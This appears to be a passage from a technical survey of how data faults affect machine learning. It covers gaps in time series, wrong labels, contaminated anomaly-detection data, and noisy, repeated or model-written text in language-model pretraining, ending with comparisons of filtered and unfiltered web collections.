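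Zero is a poor placeholder for missing traffic values because it can also mean that the link was idle. The twentyfold difference may therefore be specific to gaps filled with zeros.

### Filling gaps or showing them to the network

The best-known network that takes the pattern of gaps as an input is GRU-D, a recurrent model that Zhengping Che and colleagues published in 2018. At each step it receives the reading if there is one, a mark that says whether it is missing, and the time since the last real reading. It replaces a missing value with

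γ × (last observed value) + (1 − γ) × (average value),

where γ starts near 1 and shrinks as the gap grows, at a rate that the network learns for each variable. If a patient's last heart rate was 110, the average is 80 and γ has fallen to 0.5, GRU-D uses 95. It also lets its internal summary fade during a gap. Because it sees the marks, it can learn from the absence itself, for instance that doctors order a certain blood test only when they are worried.

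The more common approach is to fill the gaps first and then train an ordinary model. *TSI-Bench* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared 28 filling methods on eight datasets in 34,804 experiments. Runs of missing values were harder to fill than isolated points. This is consistent with the traffic study, since a long gap can be hard to fill but have little effect on forecasts for the rest of the series.

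When 10% of individual readings were missing, filling each gap with a straight line between the neighbouring readings beat every neural network on three of the eight datasets. On hourly electricity consumption, this method's average error was 0.065, compared with 0.213 for the best network and 1.011 for TimesNet.

Filling in missing values well improved later predictions. Du and colleagues removed half the readings, in blocks, from a dataset on electrical transformers, then used boosted trees to predict a number from the filled series. The error was 0.826 after filling with BRITS, a recurrent network, and 1.413 after filling with the average. On a dataset of intensive-care patients with 80% of values missing, they report that AUC rose from 0.771 without filling to 0.852 after filling with iTransformer.

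*Discretizing Continuous Time Series for Imputation with Masked Diffusion Training* (2026) reports a similar effect on forecasts. The researchers trained one forecaster on complete energy data, then tested it on inputs with gaps filled by different methods. The paper's new method cut the forecast error by 16% to 26% compared with two other methods. Only the test inputs had gaps, so the experiment doesn't measure how gaps affect training.

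Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Missing Values*, argue that filling in missing values often makes forecasts worse. They removed 20% to 70% of the readings from several datasets and trained seven modern forecasters both on the incomplete series and on series that TimesNet had filled. On the electricity-transformer dataset ETTh1, filling raised the average absolute error of all seven, with PatchTST's rising from 0.324 to 0.386. On Los Angeles road traffic data, filling lowered the average absolute error of six forecasters but raised the squared error of six, which suggests that typical errors shrank while the largest ones grew.

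The result is stronger evidence against poor filling than against filling in general. Yang and colleagues trained TimesNet with 10% of readings missing, then had it fill series that lacked up to 70%. Some of the greatest harm was on electricity consumption data, where PatchTST's error nearly tripled, from 0.036 to 0.105. In tests by Du and colleagues, TimesNet did much worse than a straight line on this kind of data.

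Yang and colleagues also used air-quality records with natural gaps, which few of these experiments do. All the models they tried had larger errors after training on filled records than on the incomplete ones. They scored the models only on real readings, so mistakes in the filled values could not affect the score directly.

Another way to avoid filling is to treat each reading of each variable as a separate input and have the attention step skip the missing ones. Neog, Daw and colleagues (2025), in *Masking the Gaps*, tested such a model with 60% to 90% of readings removed. It consistently outperformed forecasters with filled inputs on one of three forecasting datasets and did about as well on the other two. The filling method again made a large difference, with iTransformer doing much worse when its training data had been filled by a simple nearest-neighbour method.

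Together, the experiments support filling gaps with a method tested on the same dataset, and training on the incomplete series when no method passes the test.

### Wrong labels in time-series classification

In time-series classification, each series has one label, such as a diagnosis, and the experiments are designed like those on images. *Robust and Efficient Noisy-Label Time-Series Classification via Dynamic Time Warping* (2026) uses four public datasets, spreads the wrong labels evenly over the other classes and leaves the test set unchanged. *Estimating the electrical power output of industrial devices with end-to-end time-series classification* (2021) covers ten datasets and adds class-dependent noise.

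Both studies use the UCR archive, where many datasets have at most a few hundred training series. By the formula for the value of noisy labels, 100 two-class series with 30% of labels flipped are worth about 16 correctly labeled ones. These results, like those from small tables, may therefore overstate the harm from random errors in a large collection.

Some tasks require a label at every step, such as whether a wearer is asleep or awake each minute. In *Learning from Time Series under Temporal Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Gerych and colleagues (2024) note that the quality of these labels can improve, worsen or rise and fall periodically. They model the noise with error probabilities that change over time instead of one fixed transition matrix. Their method, which estimates these probabilities from the data, consistently outperformed methods that assume a fixed matrix.

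The timing of label errors matters. Suppose wearers mislabel 10% of minutes during 16 daytime hours and 60% during eight hours of night. The overall noise rate is about 27%, well below the 50% limit for two classes, but most of the night labels are wrong. A network that can recognise night from the readings will learn the wrong answer for it, just as biased labels mislead a model about a recognisable subgroup in a table.

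### Anomalies hidden in normal data

Anomaly detectors look for machine faults, intrusions or irregular heartbeats. Because labelled anomalies are rare, engineers usually train a detector on data they believe to be normal and have it flag whatever deviates from the learned pattern. If the training data contain unnoticed anomalies, the detector learns them as normal and misses similar ones later.

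Anomalies are common in the training data of time series anomaly detection benchmarks. According to *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026), 122 of the 259 series in the YAHOO benchmark have anomalies in their training portion, and about 74% of training windows in the TODS benchmark contain at least one. The share of anomalous readings can be far lower than the share of affected windows. If 1% of readings are anomalous and scattered at random, about 63% of windows of 100 readings contain an anomaly.

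Contaminated benchmarks also differ from clean ones in other ways, so researchers isolate the effect of contamination by varying it within a dataset. *Calibrated One-class Classification for Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2022) reports an experiment on two datasets that began with anomalies in 24% and 16% of the training sequences. The researchers removed these anomalies in steps, and every detector did worse with more contamination. But they moved the removed anomalies to the test set, which inflates the scores at low contamination and accounts for some of the measured decline. For example, a detector that finds 80% of anomalies and wrongly flags 10% of normal sequences has an F1 score of 0.59 when a tenth of the test sequences are anomalous and 0.73 when a fifth are.

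In *COMET* (2026), the developers injected artificial anomalies into 5%, 10% and 25% of the training steps, retrained eight detectors and left the test sets unchanged. They argue that their own detector resists contamination because it averages a new reading's distance to several stored normal patterns, so a few bad entries can't change the result much.

In most of these tests, detectors with no protection get steadily worse as contamination of the training data increases. *Contaminated Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection with Spatio-Temporal Graph Conditional Diffusion Models* (2023) found this on heart recordings, both when more of the training data were abnormal and when the abnormal recordings were more varied. A general detector in *Towards a General Time Series Anomaly Detector with Adaptive Bottlenecks* (2024) lost only some performance with up to 10% anomalies in its pretraining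 data. In a controlled test on 17 series, the 2026 study that counted the YAHOO anomalies found a clearer loss at 20% to 30%. Nearly all of this evidence comes from papers that propose a detector designed to withstand contamination, so their authors had a reason to choose test conditions that suit it.

### Whether imperfect series can help

Contamination can even help a detector that identifies it. *IMPACT* (2026) uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's predictions, to find suspicious examples in supposedly normal data. It then relabels them as anomalies and trains on them. On two datasets, performance rose as contamination increased, because the detector had more anomalies to learn from. Rival methods that left the same examples labelled as normal got worse.

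Wang, Lu and Zhang (2025) claim in *IdealTSF* that noisy and incomplete series can improve forecasts. They first train the attention part of a small forecaster on copies of the input damaged by sudden jumps, added noise and deleted stretches. They then train it on the original series alongside a smoothed version. Leaving out the first stage raised the squared error by 8% to 24% on four electricity transformer datasets.

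That comparison shows that training on damaged copies helps this particular model, but not that faulty records help. Wang and colleagues damage the inputs afresh in each training batch and keep the correct future values as targets. Their method resembles the changing input noise that Christopher Bishop showed acts as regularisation, whereas a real sensor fault stays the same throughout training and also corrupts the targets.

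Wang and colleagues write that IdealTSF ranks among the top two on every dataset, but on ETTm1, an electricity-transformer dataset, its squared error of 0.409 is the highest of the eight models they list. A direct test of the paper's claim about faulty data would be to train the same forecaster on a series with its original faults and on a corrected copy, then score both versions on clean readings. The equivalent test for large forecasters is to pretrain them on filtered and unfiltered collections of series and compare the results.

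## Experiments that add noise, repetition or model-written text to pretraining

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word of its training text, so gibberish is both a bad target and a bad input for predicting the words that follow. To measure the harm, researchers add known amounts of bad text to a fairly clean collection, train models on the mixtures, and compare their loss on clean text. They count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

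### Random tokens in a small model

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a web collection of 8 billion tokens. They mixed in sequences of randomly drawn tokens until these made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the training data. The loss on clean text rose by only 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20%. The increase was even smaller when they compared models trained on the same amount of clean text, so part of it came from noise replacing real text.

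Ru and colleagues attribute this robustness to the lack of overlap between gibberish and real text. A random string almost never matches the start of a real sentence, so a model can adjust its predictions for gibberish without changing its predictions for English. They think the same reasoning explains why one model can learn both English and French. A model also has little to learn from random tokens. If all 50,256 tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely, the lowest possible loss is ln 50,256, or about 10.8, and a model reaches it by giving every token the same probability.

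A low loss does not guarantee a useful model, however. In another run, Ru and colleagues drew 5% noise from a narrow band of the vocabulary. This raised the loss less than noise from the whole vocabulary did, but they report a 1.5% drop in accuracy when a linear classifier used the model's representations to classify texts, for example as positive or negative reviews. Average accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 71.2% for the model trained on clean text. With a small multilayer perceptron as the classifier, accuracy did not drop (71.1%, compared with 71.0%).

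### Noise that makes training collapse

Real gibberish often uses few symbols, as in a hash code made of digits and a handful of letters. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, found that such noise can make training diverge, meaning that the loss jumps and stays high. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its lowest value for at least 600 steps. Runs that differ only in their random seed, which determines the starting parameters, can end differently, so the researchers ran each setting 20 times. None of the runs on clean text diverged.

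The experiments began with a model of 540 million parameters and text in which 55% of the tokens were noise. Divergence became more likely as the noise vocabulary shrank from all 200,000 tokens to 50,000 and eventually to five. The choice of the five tokens hardly mattered, even though some sets appeared millions of times in the clean text and others never did. One untested explanation is that a model may gain more from recognising noise drawn from only five tokens, because it can then cut its loss on those tokens to ln 5, or 1.6, compared with 12.2 for noise from the whole vocabulary.

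Inserting noise between real tokens caused more divergence than overwriting real tokens, even though insertion keeps all the original text. At a 20% noise rate, insertion adds 25 tokens to a 100-token document, while overwriting replaces about 20 of the 100.

Larger models diverged more often, mainly because they had more layers. Widening a ten-layer model from 540 million to 3.4 billion parameters changed the divergence rate little, but increasing depth from 5 to 35 layers at a fixed width (1.1 to 2.5 billion parameters) raised it sharply. With only 5% noise, the 35-layer model diverged in three of 20 runs (15%), so the true rate could be from about 3% to 38%.

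These results are compatible with those of Ru and colleagues, who used small models and mostly noise drawn from the whole vocabulary, which did the least harm in the later tests. Zhang and colleagues used noise rates of 30% to 70% in many of their experiments, far above what a company would knowingly leave in its data. Neither study covers fluent but low-quality text, such as social-media junk.

Engineers who see a run diverge need to know whether to blame the data or a learning rate that is too high. Zhang and colleagues found that the attention scores can tell them. To decide how much weight an earlier token *j* should get when processing token *i*, a transformer computes a score called an attention logit,

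*z* = (*q* · *k*) / √*d*,

where *q* is a list of *d* numbers computed from token *i* and *k* is a similar list computed from token *j*. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 73% and 27%, but scores of 2,000 and 1,000 give practically 100% and 0%. With scores that large, each token draws on a single earlier token, and training becomes unstable.

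The researchers recorded the largest score at step 1,000. Settings with a high learning rate and clean data began to diverge once this score passed about 4,000. Settings with noisy data began to diverge at about 1,800, and their scores never reached 4,000, even when every run failed. A diverged run whose largest score falls between the two values probably has a data problem. The thresholds apply to a setting rather than a single run, so some runs above 1,800 remain stable. They also depend on the training schedule. An earlier study of high learning rates found a threshold of 10,000 at step 2,000.

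QK-layernorm, a change to the architecture, prevents the collapse by rescaling *q* and *k* to a standard size before the model compares them, which keeps the scores small. With it, no run diverged even at 70% noise, where all 20 runs had failed without it. But cleaning the data is better, because noise raised the loss on clean tokens even in runs that stayed stable.

### A scaling law with a term for quality

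Engineers use scaling laws to predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data before they pay for a large run. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added data quality to the best-known one, the Chinchilla law:

*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/(*D*^β *Q*^γ) + *E*.

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *Q* is the quality of the data, which ranges from just above 0 to 1, where 1 means clean data. The remaining constants come from experiments, and *E* is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become.

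Subramanyam and colleagues propose two ways to estimate *Q*. The simpler is 1 minus the share of corrupted data. The other is *Q* = e^(−Δ), where the deficiency score Δ is a weighted sum of measures of noise, poor coverage, repetition and model-written text. A Δ of 0.1 gives a *Q* of 0.90, and 0.7 gives 0.50. Users have to choose the weights, and the experiments tested only noise.

The team trained a small eight-layer model on 0.1, 1 or 10 billion tokens from C4, a cleaned web collection. They corrupted between 0% and 50% of the documents by replacing half the tokens in each with random ones. They set *Q* to the share of untouched documents, so only a quarter of all tokens were wrong at *Q* = 0.5. They ran each combination of token count and quality three times. One of their two fitting methods gave *B* = 1,441.5, β = 0.396, γ = 0.401 and *E* = 3.439. *E* includes the effect of model size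 because all the models were the same size. The table applies these constants to four datasets.

| Training data | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.03 billion tokens, all documents clean | 3.83 | 3.82 |
| 1.03 billion tokens, half the documents corrupted | 3.95 | 3.95 |
| 0.51 billion tokens, all documents clean | 3.95 | – |
| 2.06 billion tokens, half the documents corrupted | 3.83 | – |

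Since β and γ are almost equal, halving the quality raises the loss about as much as halving the amount of data. The model learns roughly as much as if the corrupted documents were missing. According to the formula, deleting them would halve the cost of training without changing the loss, while replacing them with clean documents would lower the loss. The image experiments by Rolnick and colleagues showed the same pattern.

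Subramanyam and colleagues describe the effect of noise as milder than theory predicts, but only their experiment on English-to-German translation supports this. They compare γ with the exponents of 1 or 2 that follow from simple models of noise, and γ is well below both. But those exponents apply to the effective amount of data, which the law then raises to the power β, so the matching figure is γ/β. This ratio is about 1 for language modelling. In the translation experiment it was about 0.7, so halving the quality did as much harm as losing 38% of the data.

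The formula also underestimates the harm in the largest dataset, which has 10 billion tokens. Corrupting half the documents raised the loss by 0.087, compared with a predicted 0.050. If the error continues to grow with scale, the formula would underestimate the harm from noise in commercial models, which train on trillions of tokens.

### Brief training on synthetic sequences first

Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, prepared a language model for noisy text instead of cleaning the text. They generated sequences of tokens with 1,000 small recurrent networks that had random parameters. The sequences look like noise, but each token depends on the ones before it. They trained the language model briefly on these sequences before training it on any real text.

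The preparatory stage took 65 million tokens for a model with a billion parameters. The researchers then replaced up to 15% of the real training sequences with random tokens. At 15%, the prepared model needed 49% fewer tokens of ordinary pretraining to match the final loss of an unprepared one. Preparing the model on strings of matched brackets, a simple formal language (a set of strings defined by exact rules), helped less, and preparing it on random tokens hardly helped.

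When ordinary pretraining began, the prepared models gave more weight to links between corrupted tokens than the unprepared ones did, so the preparation does not teach the model to ignore noise in advance. Within 2,000 steps this had reversed. The unprepared models increasingly used corrupted tokens to predict other corrupted tokens, while the prepared ones learned not to.

In a control experiment with a smaller model, the preparation lowered the loss by 0.026 on clean data and by 0.052 when half the sequences were random, so some of the benefit does not depend on noise. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, prepared models on bracket strings and then trained them on clean text in six languages, with three seeds per setting. In many settings the preparation helped with one seed and hurt with another, which is a reason for caution about such methods. They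 did not test sequences from recurrent networks, and Guo and colleagues saw little variation among their three seeds, but so far the noise results come from a single team.

### Repeated text

Web text contains many duplicates, which language models tend to memorise. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found a 61-word sentence that appeared more than 60,000 times in C4. More than 1% of the text that models produced without a prompt was copied exactly from training data. Models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text ten times less often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) showed that the rate at which a model reproduces a passage grows faster than the number of copies in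 its training data. Removing duplicates therefore also helps protect personal details in the text.

Repetition also harms predictions on new text. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez and colleagues reported that repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times, which filled about a tenth of the training tokens, made a model with 800 million parameters perform like one with 400 million. The loss on new text could also rise partway through training before falling again, a form of double descent. They suspect the damage is worst when a model can only just memorise the repeated text, because doing so uses up much of its capacity.

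Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with current training budgets in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*. They trained six models with 34 to 344 million parameters, and repeated documents always made up 10% of the tokens. They varied only the makeup of that 10%, from a large set of documents repeated a few times to a tiny set repeated thousands of times.

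Repeating a medium-sized set of text a moderate number of times did more harm than repeating a large set a few times or a tiny set many times. A large set still contains much that is new, and a tiny set takes little capacity to memorise. The most harmful combination was about 50,000 tokens repeated 1,400 times for the smallest model and about 4.5 million tokens repeated 155 times for the largest. A larger model can memorise more, so it takes a larger set to do the most harm.

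In the worst cases the loss rose by only 1% to 4%, but loss falls so slowly with extra computation that making up even a small rise takes much more of it. Chudnovsky and colleagues calculated that the largest model had the same loss as a model trained on clean data with 67% of the computation. It had used 10% of its computation on repeated text and lost the benefit of 33%. The smallest model lost the benefit of 19%. The exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on a curve fitted to six training runs.

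Repeating all the text equally does much less harm. Chudnovsky and colleagues cite the finding in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that training for up to about four passes over the same text does almost no harm. Repetition can also help with a rare kind of text. In *Memorization Sinks* (2025), repeating a small set of children's stories improved a model's predictions on new stories, although the model also memorised the ones it had seen.

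*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that what counts as a duplicate depends on the model. The study compared the parameter updates from a document with those from its translation. In small models, the two updates were no more alike than updates from unrelated English documents, because the models responded mainly to the surface of the text. In more capable models, the two updates pointed in similar directions, so the models learned less from seeing the translation as well as the original.

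Kazdan and colleagues estimate how many independent documents a collection is worth. If it has *n* documents drawn at random from *K* distinct meanings, its effective size is about

*n* / (1 + ρ(*n* − 1)/*K*),

where ρ runs from 0 for a model that treats two versions of the same content as unrelated to 1 for a model that treats them as copies. With 100 million documents and 100 million meanings, the collection is worth 100 million documents to the first kind of model and 50 million to the second. In their training experiments, a limited number of distinct documents barely affected small models but increasingly held back larger ones. Those experiments used exact copies as a worst case, since the team could not afford models large enough to treat paraphrases as duplicates. The results are still a warning for engineers who use small trial runs to predict the loss of a large one.

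### Model-written text

Model-written text can also lack variety. Kazdan and colleagues drew samples of increasing size and measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour. Close matches began to accumulate in samples about one-tenth as large when the documents came from a collection of 44 million model-written documents rather than from filtered web text.

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues drew attention to model collapse, which happens when models train on their own output over many generations. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes it as a gradual forgetting of the original data that ends in uniform and often meaningless text. Rare content is easily lost. If a phrase occurs in one of every 10,000 sentences, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes 10,000 sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them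 contains the phrase. If none does, a model trained only on those sentences will never see the phrase, and neither will any later model in the chain.

Collapse depends on discarding the original text. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) recounts work by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who kept the real data and added each generation's output to it. The error then stays within a fixed limit. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for data that follow a bell curve. Collapse is unavoidable if each generation fully replaces the real data, but keeping even 1% of real data changes the outcome. With full replacement, the lower bound on the damage at first grows with the square of the number of generations.

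Synthetic text can harm a model even when real data is kept in the training set. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This doesn't contradict the more hopeful results, which concern whether errors build up from one generation to the next. Even if they don't, a fixed share of text with consistent faults can cause errors that more data of the same mixture won't remove, just as adding rows to a table doesn't correct biased labels. *Context Collapse* also reports the objection that researchers use "model collapse" for several different failures, which makes their claims hard to compare.

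The largest test under realistic conditions covers a single generation of model-written text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They combined unfiltered web text with two kinds of text from a 7-billion-parameter model. One kind was existing web pages rewritten in clear prose or as questions and answers, and the other was new textbook chapters written from a few keywords.

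| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| rewritten pages only | no faster |
| one third rewritten pages, two thirds web text | same loss with 5 to 10 times less training at large data budgets |
| textbooks only | clearly worse |
| two thirds textbooks, one third web text | worse |
| one third textbooks, two thirds web text | better after about 20 billion tokens |

Rewritten pages keep the content of a real source, while textbooks written from keywords contain only what the generating model has already learned. This may be why rewritten pages did no damage even when they made up all the training data. Kang and colleagues say only the textbook results resemble the pattern predicted by theories of model collapse.

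The size of the gain from rewritten pages is uncertain. The comparison was with unfiltered web text, so part of the gain may come from cleaning up bad pages, which an ordinary filter could also have done. The predictions for the largest budgets extrapolate to 8 trillion tokens from curves fitted to runs of up to 100 billion.

Kang and colleagues also found that, with the data fixed at 50 billion tokens, the advantage of making one third of it synthetic textbooks shrank as the model grew. A possible reason, suggested by the repetition experiments, is that more capable models gain less from documents that express the same content in different words, but Kang and colleagues did not test this.

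## Filtered against unfiltered collections for pretraining

Web data has all its faults mixed together, unlike text with faults added on purpose, and anyone who trains a large model has to decide which pages, pictures or series to leave out. Researchers test these decisions with filtering comparisons, often by applying several filters to the same pool (the full unfiltered collection).

### One pool of captioned pictures

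*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of this kind for CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions. Its pool holds 12.8 billion captioned pictures from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each participant chooses a subset, trains a model on it with the same code and settings as everyone else, and tests the model on 38 classification and retrieval tasks. The model gets no extra training for these tasks. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with a short text for each class and picks the closest match.

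The rules fix how many pairs the model processes in training, but not the size of the training set. If the total is 12.8 billion, a model can train on 6.4 billion pairs twice each or 3.2 billion pairs four times each. A strict filter that produces the best model therefore does so with the same amount of training compute.

Even the "unfiltered" pool had already been partly filtered. Gadre and colleagues removed the roughly 19% of downloaded pairs that contained explicit or otherwise unsafe material, as well as near-copies of test pictures. The remaining pairs still included many captions that had little to do with their pictures.

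The most useful filter scores each image-caption pair with OpenAI's CLIP model and keeps the pairs whose caption fits the picture well. LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures, was made with a strict version of this filter that keeps about 10% of the pool. The table shows the share of ImageNet photographs that the trained models classified correctly.

| Pairs in the pool, and pairs processed in training | No filter | LAION's rule | Best-fitting 30% | Best-fitting 30% that also resemble ImageNet pictures |
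|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | 2.5% | 3.1% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| 128 million | 17.6% | 23.0% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| 1.28 billion | 45.9% | 55.3% | 57.8% | 63.1% |
| 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 75.5% | 76.4% | 79.2% |

Every filter in the table beats the full pool at every scale. At the largest scale, the winning subset has only 1.4 billion pairs, so the model trained on each one about nine times. Random subsets never beat the full pool, so the gain comes from which pairs the filter keeps. OpenAI's CLIP model, with the same architecture and amount of training, reached 75.5%.

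Part of the 6.9-point gain comes from tailoring the data to the test, because the last filter selects pictures similar to ImageNet's training pictures. The average score across all 38 tasks rose less, from 0.621 to 0.663. The filters also depend on data from outside the pool, since OpenAI trained the scoring model on 400 million pairs of its own.

### A text pipeline step by step

In 2024, Jeffrey Li and colleagues followed with DCLM (DataComp for language models). Its pool holds 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl pages archived before 2023, and its main filtered dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has about 3.8 trillion. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied parts of the DCLM pipeline to a random sample of 670 million tokens, which shows how much each part removes.

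The English filter scores each document with a small text classifier and drops those below a threshold. The repetition filter splits a document into lines, paragraphs and short runs of words, and drops it if too many of these pieces are duplicates, as on a page of mostly repeated menus. The stop-word filter keeps a document only if common English words such as "the", "of" and "with" occur at least twice, which removes many lists of product codes, for example.

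RefinedWeb, an earlier web dataset, combined these three filters with similar ones. DCLM-Baseline takes the output of that filtering, removes duplicates, and then keeps only the documents that a second classifier rates as high quality.

| Filter applied to the 670 million tokens | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| repetition only | 45.3% | 304 million |
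| stop words only | 50.4% | 338 million |
| RefinedWeb: all three and similar filters | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline: RefinedWeb, deduplication and quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

The filters overlap considerably. If the first three were independent, they would leave 6.4% of the text, but RefinedWeb keeps 13% even with its additional rules. A page in Polish, for instance, fails both the English test and the stop-word test. Deduplication and the quality classifier then remove about five-sixths of what is left. DCLM-Baseline keeps an even smaller share of the whole Common Crawl, probably because a larger collection contains more copies of the same page.

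FineWeb, another filtered web collection from 2024, has an offshoot, FineWeb-Edu, that concentrates on educational text. By then, many developers considered heavy filtering essential. Results from the smallest model that Mohri and colleagues trained, with 15 million parameters, support that view. Four of the five filtered versions beat the unfiltered sample at every length of training, up to 100 billion tokens in total, and the gap did not appear to be closing. The exception was DCLM-Baseline, which has only 14 million tokens, very few even for a model of that size.

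### When the best data run out

DataComp always sets the training budget equal to the size of the pool, so a model trained on the full pool sees each pair once. That training run never requires a choice between a good pair the model has seen thirty times and a poor one it has hardly seen. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini et al., 2024) used DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs and varied the budget from 32 million to 640 million.

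With a training budget of 128 million samples, counting repeats, LAION's filtering rule raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points over no filtering. The advantage shrank as the budget grew, and beyond about 450 million samples the unfiltered pool gave better results. At that point, training had used each filtered pair about 35 times and each unfiltered pair between three and four times.

Milder filters do better as the budget grows. Goyal and colleagues ranked pairs with T-MARS, which hides any writing in a picture before scoring it, so a picture of the words "red shoes" does not count as a picture of red shoes. According to their fitted curves for ImageNet, keeping the top 10% is best up to a budget of about 100 million, the top 20% from there to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that.

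They explain the pattern with a scaling law. The error after *n* samples is

*y* = *a* *n*^*b* + *d*,

where *d* is the error that no amount of training removes and *b* is a negative number that measures how useful the data are. The top tenth of the pool had a *b* of −0.18 and the fourth tenth a *b* of −0.10. Doubling the number of fresh samples thus cuts the removable part of the error by 12% with the best data and by 7% with the poorer data. Repetition wears this usefulness down. On a sample's next showing, after *k* earlier ones, its *b* is

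*b* × (1/2)^(*k*/τ),

where τ is the number of showings it takes to halve *b*. If τ is 5, the best tenth declines from −0.18 to about −0.10 after four showings, so fresh data from the fourth tenth are then just as useful. In the fitted curves, too, the best tenth fell behind the fourth tenth after about four passes.

The law also predicts how a mixture of subsets will perform from fits to each subset alone, so engineers don't have to train on every combination. It accurately predicted the errors of existing CLIP models that had processed up to 34 billion samples. But the crossover at 450 million may not carry over to other pools. CLIP training compares each picture with the captions of other pictures, so a pool ten times as large offers a hundred times as many comparisons, and its pairs may stay useful for more passes. Goyal and colleagues also used only one batch size, and batch size strongly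 affects CLIP training.

CLIP models often make 30 or 40 passes over their data, but language models rarely make more than four, so the same trade-off had seemed less pressing for text.

### Unfiltered text and large models

Mohri and colleagues looked for the lowest loss that models could reach when trained on each version of their 670-million-token sample, regardless of compute. They trained models of several sizes on the sample and its five filtered versions, and varied the length of training for each. They measured the loss on three other collections: the English part of C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic texts.

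The unfiltered sample was the worst choice at small computing budgets. For models with at least 330 million parameters, however, it beat all five filtered versions once training was long enough, and this happened sooner for larger models. A billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered text achieved the lowest loss, 3.37.

DCLM-Baseline might have done worse only because it had just 14 million tokens. To test this, the researchers enlarged it to 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had. The unfiltered sample and the more loosely filtered ones still gave better results with enough size and training.

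They then deliberately made the sample worse with two kinds of junk. One was documents strung together from 10,000 made-up "words" of three to eight random letters. The other was additional web pages with their words in random order, and the amount of this shuffled text was up to eight times that of the real text.

The 15-million-parameter model did worse with either kind of junk, but the gap narrowed as models grew. With 330 million parameters and about 11 billion tokens of training, every mixture with shuffled pages did better than the original sample, except the one with eight times as much junk as real text. That one was still improving when training stopped. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, so a model can learn from "Paris of is the France capital" that Paris is related to France.

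The results for random strings agree with those of Ru and colleagues, and the shuffled pages test their idea that a model can handle junk separately if it can distinguish junk from real text. At the first word of a document, a model can't yet distinguish a shuffled page from a real one because it has no earlier text to use. At that position, the model trained with twice as much shuffled text as real text lost its advantage over the model trained on real text alone.

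### Why size matters

A model needs spare capacity to keep good and bad data apart. Mohri and colleagues illustrate this with a simple linear network that has to learn *k* different tasks, each with inputs that the network can tell from those of the others. If the network can represent only *r* independent relations, the lowest error it can reach is

σ²(*r* + 1) + σ²(*r* + 2) + … + σ²(*k*) + noise,

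where σ(1), σ(2) and so on measure the importance of the relations in the data, from largest to smallest. In the simplest case there is one per task, and it is larger for tasks that are common or have a strong effect.

Suppose that predicting ordinary text has an importance of 3, predicting junk 2 and predicting chemistry 1. A network with room for only two relations learns ordinary text and junk but not chemistry, while one with room for three learns all of them. Filtering out the junk lets the small network learn chemistry and makes no difference to the large one.

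The argument fails if the network can't tell good inputs from bad ones. If many pages give the capital of France as Copenhagen, in the same style as pages that give it as Paris, even a larger network can't separate them. A filter then helps only if it removes a larger share of the wrong statements than of the right ones. For example, suppose 90% of the statements are right. A filter that keeps half of the right ones and a quarter of the wrong ones raises that figure to about 95%. A very strict filter that keeps 1% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones lowers it to about 82%.

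To estimate how common wrong statements are, the researchers searched Common Crawl for documents related to questions in four subjects from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and had a language model judge whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. Supporting documents outnumbered contradicting ones by at least twelve to one in every subject. In medical genetics, the averages were 2.80 supporting documents and 0.23 contradicting ones. These are textbook subjects with distinctive keywords, so the ratio could be much lower for rumours, health fads or politics.

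### Whether the result holds at full scale

The experiments rely on many passes over small samples. A run of 100 billion tokens repeats the RefinedWeb version more than 1,100 times and the unfiltered sample about 150 times. Mohri and colleagues chose the best training length for each dataset separately, so overtraining on the smaller ones doesn't explain the result. But the comparison mostly shows what happens once good text has run out, and a company with trillions of filtered tokens can train far longer before reaching that point.

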